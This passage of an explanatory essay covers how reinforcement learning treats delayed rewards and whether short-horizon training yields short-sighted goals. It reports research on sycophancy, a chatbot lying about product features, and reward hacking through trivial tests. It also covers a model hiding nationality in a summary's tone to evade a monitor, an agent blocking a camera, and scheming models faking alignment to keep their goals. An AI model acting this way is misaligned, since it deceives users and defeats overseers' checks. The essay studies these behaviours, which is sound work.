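But a rule based on past successes could also lock in quick solutions. Suppose 95% of an agent's successes take 10 turns and the other 5% take 40. The 90% mark is then 10 turns, and the limit falls towards 10 plus the margin. Unless the margin is at least 30 turns, the slower route stops earning any reward, even on problems that the quick route can't solve. The published experiments don't report this, but they weren't designed to compare a quick route with a slow one.

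## Could it make a trained system short-sighted in its behaviour or its goals?

Weak learning from delayed rewards can leave a system without certain skills, and under some settings it can make the system prefer a small early payoff to a larger late one. There is much less reason to think that it gives a system goals that concern only the near future. People use "short-sighted" for all of these outcomes:

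- The system lacks a skill that only late rewards teach. An agent in Key-to-Door that never learns to pick up the key is an example.
- It takes a small early payoff although it could collect a larger late one, as a policy does when it prefers A in the A/B choice.
- Its goals concern only near consequences. It would then ignore later ones even if it understood them and had the skill to bring them about.

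Short-sighted goals are hard to identify from behaviour alone. A policy that picks A may be unable to complete the steps that lead to B's reward, or it may give later points no weight. Teaching it those steps would change its choice only in the first case. A system with near-term goals can also behave patiently, for instance if someone praises it every day for progress on a long project.

The causes discussed so far support the first two outcomes to different degrees.

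| Cause | Missing skill | Early payoff over a larger late one |
|---|---|---|
| γ below the critical value | Possible, because the signal shrinks | Yes, at any batch size |
| Unrelated rewards during the delay | Yes, as in the apple experiments | Only with a further cause, such as separate normalisation |
| Rare success at later steps | Yes | Yes, until the policy gets better at those steps |
| Critic errors with λ below 1 | Yes | Yes, while the errors last |
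| A limit on the length of an attempt | Yes, if the skill takes longer than the limit | Yes, if the late reward falls outside the limit |

The experiments measured scores and choices in the tasks the systems had trained on, not the systems' goals. In those tasks, an agent that cares only about the next few steps looks the same as one that has merely learned a habit of choosing A.

### When the reward leaves out later consequences

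A system can also become short-sighted because its designers never reward later consequences. Suppose a user rates the policy immediately after it makes the A/B choice. A earns its 1 point, but the 2 points from B come too late to count. The expected update is then −p(1 − p), which favours A at every delay. A γ of 1, a perfect critic or a larger batch would not help, because the late reward is never part of training.

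In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and blamed a similar problem. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

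A thumbs-up shows that the user liked a reply, but not whether the advice later turned out well. Training on such ratings can therefore favour quick approval even if the training algorithm works perfectly. OpenAI's trials with a small number of users had the same weakness. Those users seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

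The case is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of short-term ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresh data. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment. Some people may keep enjoying flattery over time, in which case later ratings would have rewarded it too. OpenAI still responded by giving long-term user satisfaction much more weight in the objective.

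#### Rating advice after seeing how it turned out

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared immediate ratings with ratings made after a simulated outcome. They trained chatbots to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, deciding what to buy and rating the chatbot.

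The researchers also measured how well each customer actually did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8.

When customers rated the conversation immediately, their satisfaction rose during training, but their actual results fell below zero. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot claimed that two of the three options had it when none did.

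In the other version, the customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement before giving a rating. Satisfaction and actual results then rose together, and the results ended above zero. The chatbot trained this way told the customer that no option had 8K resolution. In an online study, human participants also got better results from the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings and were more satisfied with it.

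In both versions, the chatbot learns from a rating of the finished interaction, so the delay between its words and the reward can be the same in the training data. The ratings differ in how much of the future they cover. The harm from immediate ratings therefore comes from the objective, not from a weak gradient for delayed rewards.

Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the chatbot can influence. An immediate rating depends on the customer's expectations, which the chatbot can raise by exaggerating. A simulated outcome depends on what the customer buys and what the product is really like, so a false claim no longer increases the reward once the customer discovers the truth.

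Outside the shopping task, models trained on immediate ratings also did worse than the model they started from on tests of truthfulness and related qualities, while models trained on hindsight ratings did better. An objective that ignores later consequences can therefore affect behaviour beyond the task it was written for, but these tests did not measure how far ahead a model's goals extend.

### Does short-term training produce short-term goals?

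Long delays before a reward may also influence which systems engineers build. In their essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that the training signal may shrink exponentially with the number of steps before a reward, because any step can lead to a dead end. They expect engineers to train powerful systems mainly on short tasks whose results people can check, such as designing a bridge or writing a program. Training a system to run a company for ten years would be much harder.

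This is the same decline as in the calculation for rare success, and pretraining and curricula can slow it. Researchers now train language-model agents on tasks of up to 75 turns, so the essay's other premise, that reinforcement learning has had little success outside games and similarly simple settings, no longer holds. But those tasks are still far shorter than ten years of running a company, and nobody can repeat those ten years thousands of times to collect training data.

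#### Barak and Edelman's argument about goals

Barak and Edelman then argue that short-term training will not reliably produce a long-term goal unless that goal correlates with success on the training objective. They count a system as having a goal if pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of its past actions.

One of their examples is an AI programmer that earns a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests. Once in use, the AI also writes the tests for its own future work, so it could write a faulty test, accept a low reward on the current task and then score highly on later ones. They think this worry is unfounded because training rewarded each task separately, so it never taught the AI to give up reward on one task to earn more on another.

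They make the same point about GPT-3, an early large language model trained to predict the next word in human writing. If it wrote "blah" over and over, the first few repetitions would be hard to predict, but later ones would be easy. A system that tried to maximise its total prediction score might do this despite the low scores at the start. GPT-3 does not, because it learned to predict text that people had written, not text it had made predictable itself.

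These examples support only the conclusion that training does not directly encourage sacrifices for rewards it never counts. A system might still acquire a long-term goal another way, and a reply to the essay focuses on that possibility.

#### The case for long-term goals from short tasks

One commenter agreed that AI systems trained on short tasks should be weaker at complex skills that people can judge only over long periods, but did not see this as strong evidence against long-term goals, or even against simple long-term behaviour. Language models learn a lot about how events unfold over years, although they are pretrained only to predict the next word. A developer could then train such a model fairly quickly to pursue a distant goal. The commenter also thought that most planning consists of short pieces of reasoning applied to a long-term question, so it may not require much training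 on long tasks.

According to the same reply, short-term training could also create long-term goals by accident. Suppose a company rewards an AI programmer for how well its software runs in the first hour. The AI learns to hide faults during that hour, and the company discovers them a week later. If the company then penalises those cases, the AI may learn to stop hiding faults, or to hide them for longer than a week, which would extend its planning well beyond the original hour.

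The commenter's other scenario requires a system that already has some long-term goal and understands that it is in training. Such a system might perform well so that training does not change its goal. Many long-term goals could motivate good performance for this reason, but few short-term goals would. The commenter called the scenario speculative and gave it about a 25% chance of becoming a serious, hard-to-fix problem in time to matter.

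A plausible counterargument is that a system that simply aims for the reward might perform slightly better in training than one with an unrelated long-term goal. The system with the long-term goal has to work out in each attempt that high rewards would serve that goal. The reward-seeking system can skip this reasoning, and gradient descent can improve its methods directly. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how the system works internally, and neither side has experiments that settle the question.

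The dispute over goals depends only slightly on whether delayed rewards give weaker gradients. If late rewards contribute little to the update, training does little to make the system care about late consequences, but it does not necessarily discourage the system from caring about them.

### How far training looks ahead and how far a model cares

Carlsmith, a philosopher, makes this distinction precise in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. He defines the "incentivized episode" as the period over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January to July, this period may be much shorter than six months, but it cannot be longer, because no update could have depended on anything that happened after training ended.

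The model's own concern for the future can extend beyond this period. In Carlsmith's example, a model is trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It could learn the goal of getting coins within ten minutes or of getting them over all time. If both goals lead to the same behaviour during training, they earn the same reward, and the gradients do not favour either one. He compares this with evolution, which has had only a few billion years to select for anything, yet has produced some people who care about what happens trillions of years from now.

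Discounting would penalise the long-term goal only when pursuing it means the model collects fewer coins early on, not when collecting coins now is also the best way to get more later. Noise is even less selective, because on average it favours neither goal.

#### Where one episode ends

The period that training rewards may differ from what engineers call an episode. Carlsmith describes a test in which an agent makes one choice a day, and each day counts as a separate episode. The agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, simple policy-gradient agents learned to take the point, as expected from the basic formula, in which the return includes only rewards from the same episode.

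Q-learning, which learns a value for each action instead of following a policy gradient, gave a different result. Under some settings, the agents cooperated almost 90% of the time, although the algorithm did not count rewards from future episodes. According to Carlsmith, an agent that often cooperates also often starts its day with 10 points from the day before, and Q-learning gives cooperation some of the credit for those points. So engineers cannot tell from γ alone how delayed a reward can be and still affect what a system learns.

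Carlsmith also considers training with episodes a month long. This gives a model no direct reason to care about the following year, and it penalises giving up reward within the month for something later. He still suspects that long episodes make longer-term goals somewhat more likely, because the model gets used to thinking about distant consequences. He describes part of this intuition as hazy and hard to justify.

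A company that wants an AI to maximise next year's profit faces the reverse problem. It cannot wait a year after every attempt, so it might reward actions that its staff expect to raise profit. This could produce a long-term goal from short episodes, but possibly the wrong one. Staff may be able to judge whether a plan looks profitable but not whether it will harm other people. Two long-term goals could then earn the same reward today even if they would lead to very different results after a year.

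#### Short-sighted training and short-sighted thinking

In this literature, "myopic" means concerned only with immediate reward. *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that myopic training does not guarantee myopic cognition, meaning short-sightedness in how the system reasons.

Its main example is a button that gives an agent 1 point now but takes 10 points from the agent in the next episode. Even an agent that cares only about its current reward might leave the button alone if it believes that earlier versions of itself reason exactly as it does, and so treats its own decision as evidence about theirs. If every version presses the button, each one after the first ends up with −9 points, whereas each gets 0 if none of them presses it.

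Uncertainty could have a similar effect. In another version, pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which step it is on should not press if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past that step. A third agent might leave the button alone because its only goal is not to press buttons, without considering the future.

These thought experiments involve agents with unusual beliefs or goals, and they do not show that trained models reason this way. They do show that an agent can behave patiently while caring only about the present. Knowing how training treats delayed rewards is therefore not enough to predict how the trained system will reason.

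### MONA: cutting out future rewards deliberately

Some researchers want training to ignore future rewards, because a system that plans for them may find ways to cheat. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that removes future rewards from the update entirely. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The difference from ordinary training lies in what each action tries to maximise:

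- Ordinary training: immediate reward + all later rewards, possibly discounted
- MONA: immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The overseer, which can be a person or another AI, judges how useful the action is likely to be for the rest of the task. The system can therefore learn to take actions whose benefits come later, as long as the overseer can see why they would help. For MONA to work, the overseer's approval must not depend on what happens after the action.

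The method targets what the paper calls multi-step reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward through several undesirable steps that work only in combination. For example, an agent might first disable a check and then do something the check would have caught. If the agent gets no credit for disabling the check when the reward comes later, it has no incentive to disable it. The paper proves, for an idealised agent, that ordinary training gives an incentive to influence all later states and rewards, while MONA gives an incentive to influence only the current state, reward and approval.

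#### Writing tests that are too easy

In the first of three experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. The model earned up to 1 point for valid, correct tests and up to 1 point for code that passed them. The researchers compared ordinary training with MONA, using the same rewards and ten runs for each.

With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. For example, it might test only that an empty list gives 0 and then write code that always returns 0. It received a high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA model received a lower training reward but wrote better programs.

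This is almost the same situation as Barak and Edelman's AI programmer. The result supports their claim that the trick does not appear when training rewards each step separately, and shows how easily it appears when training adds the rewards together, even across only two steps. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer. They did this to leave room for improvement, since the original model was already good at such problems, and they think this affected learning in subtle ways.

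#### Hiding information in a loan summary

In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. Another model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers designed the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The first model could therefore earn the most reward by using nationality, which the designers did not want it to do.

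The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. When the researchers changed only a teacher's nationality, from Welsh to English, the summary described the same finances more negatively. The monitor almost never detected this, and average penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The model's decisions were also better than would have been possible without information about nationality, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers swapped nationalities but kept the correct answers the same.

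The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and the swap did not affect it. The researchers ran each method five times.

MONA failed when the researchers based approval on outcomes. A fixed copy of a model read the summary and made the loan decision, and the approval depended on the quality of that decision. The model being trained again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. Each update still optimised only one step ahead, but the approval for that step now included the future reward.

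#### Blocking a camera

The third experiment used a simple grid world where an agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 points for each step in which it didn't. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. The agent could cheat by obstructing the camera's view with one block, pushing the other into the hole and then pushing in the first.

The researchers calculated the agent's best behaviour for different horizons directly, so sampling noise did not affect the results. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single block as intended. With a long enough horizon, it blocked the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but at some horizons it performed well without cheating even when the approval was very noisy.

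#### Why a weak signal is not a substitute

MONA gives future rewards a weight of zero, whereas the mechanisms in earlier sections only weaken their influence or make it less reliable. Suppose that writing trivial tests lowers the model's reward by 0.1 points at the first step and raises it by 0.5 points at the second. With γ = 0.99, the later gain counts for 0.495 points, so ordinary training favours the trick. Noise in the rewards would make the trick slower to learn but leave its average advantage unchanged. MONA includes only the loss of 0.1 points, so it discourages the trick however much data the model trains on.

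A developer therefore could not rely on weak delayed signals to prevent long-term cheating. Better critics, larger batches and a higher γ all make training more effective, and they would also make it better at finding ways to cheat over the long term. Farquhar and colleagues describe a middle option that counts rewards from the next M steps in full and, unlike discounting, gives later rewards no direct weight. Those later rewards can still have complicated indirect effects if M is greater than one.

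Even an exact cut only removes an incentive, so if the trick doesn't lower the reward at the first step, MONA neither encourages nor discourages it. Filan said in an interview with David Lindner, one of the researchers, that if tests earned reward only for being correct, trivial tests would score as well as thorough ones, and the model might write them because they are easy. Lindner replied that the grading model probably also gave more thorough tests higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thinks a human overseer would do the same, but the team did not run the experiment with a reward for correctness alone. How well MONA works in practice may therefore depend on whether the overseer at least slightly prefers the honest option.

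#### What MONA costs

MONA also prevents a system from learning good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo's Move 37, which experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose cheating they thought developers could still detect and correct. They developed it for future systems whose plans people may be unable to judge.

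The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, and a penalty on long programs was needed to discourage this. Similarly, a chatbot could still flatter users in a single reply. Engineers would have to make each step small enough for an overseer to judge reliably.

The advice to keep outcomes out of the approval applies when the outcome is a poor measure of what the designers want. In the loan task, a decision could succeed because it used nationality, so rewarding the outcome encouraged the behaviour the designers were trying to prevent. The outcome was a better measure in *RLHS*, where showing it to people made the chatbot more honest. A customer who discovers that a television lacks 8K resolution can give a more accurate rating.

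In MONA, the model wrote useful tests for a later step even though training gave it no credit for later rewards. Short-horizon training need not produce short-sighted behaviour if the immediate reward contains good judgements about the future. It also does not guarantee short-term goals. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model might still carry out a multi-step hack for reasons that did not come from this training.

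### What METR's time horizons show

If delayed rewards prevented systems from learning long tasks, AI agents should still be confined to short ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It defines length by how long the task takes a skilled person, not by how long the model works. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* gives these figures:

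| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 minutes |
| o3 | nearly 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | around 12 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 dates from 2026, so the horizon grew from seconds to more than a working day in about seven years. This is strong evidence that current training methods can produce competence at long tasks, but weaker evidence about delayed rewards, because the measurements do not show where the competence came from. A model may learn the necessary steps from pretraining or from short exercises and then combine them.

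Models still fail more often on longer tasks, but that does not mean they undervalue late rewards. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. If it completes half of all 12-hour tasks, it would complete about 94% of one-hour tasks and 25% of 24-hour tasks. Its failures would increase with length even if it valued the final result equally at every length. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* suggests another reason, that developers probably train models on more short tasks than long ones. Short tasks are easier to create, and developers can run more of them with the same amount of compute.

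Time horizons are also weak evidence about preferences, because the tests measure whether a model can finish a task and do not offer it a smaller reward for stopping early. A model that would choose a small, quick reward over a long task could still have a long time horizon if METR only ever gave it the long task. To measure patience, an experimenter would first check that the model can reliably complete the long task when it has no alternative, then offer a smaller, quicker reward alongside it and vary the wait for the larger reward while keeping the difficulty constant. If the model switched to the quick reward as the wait grew, a lack of skill could not explain the change. Repeating the choice in unfamiliar settings would help show whether the model had learned a habit from its training tasks or had a more general preference for early rewards.
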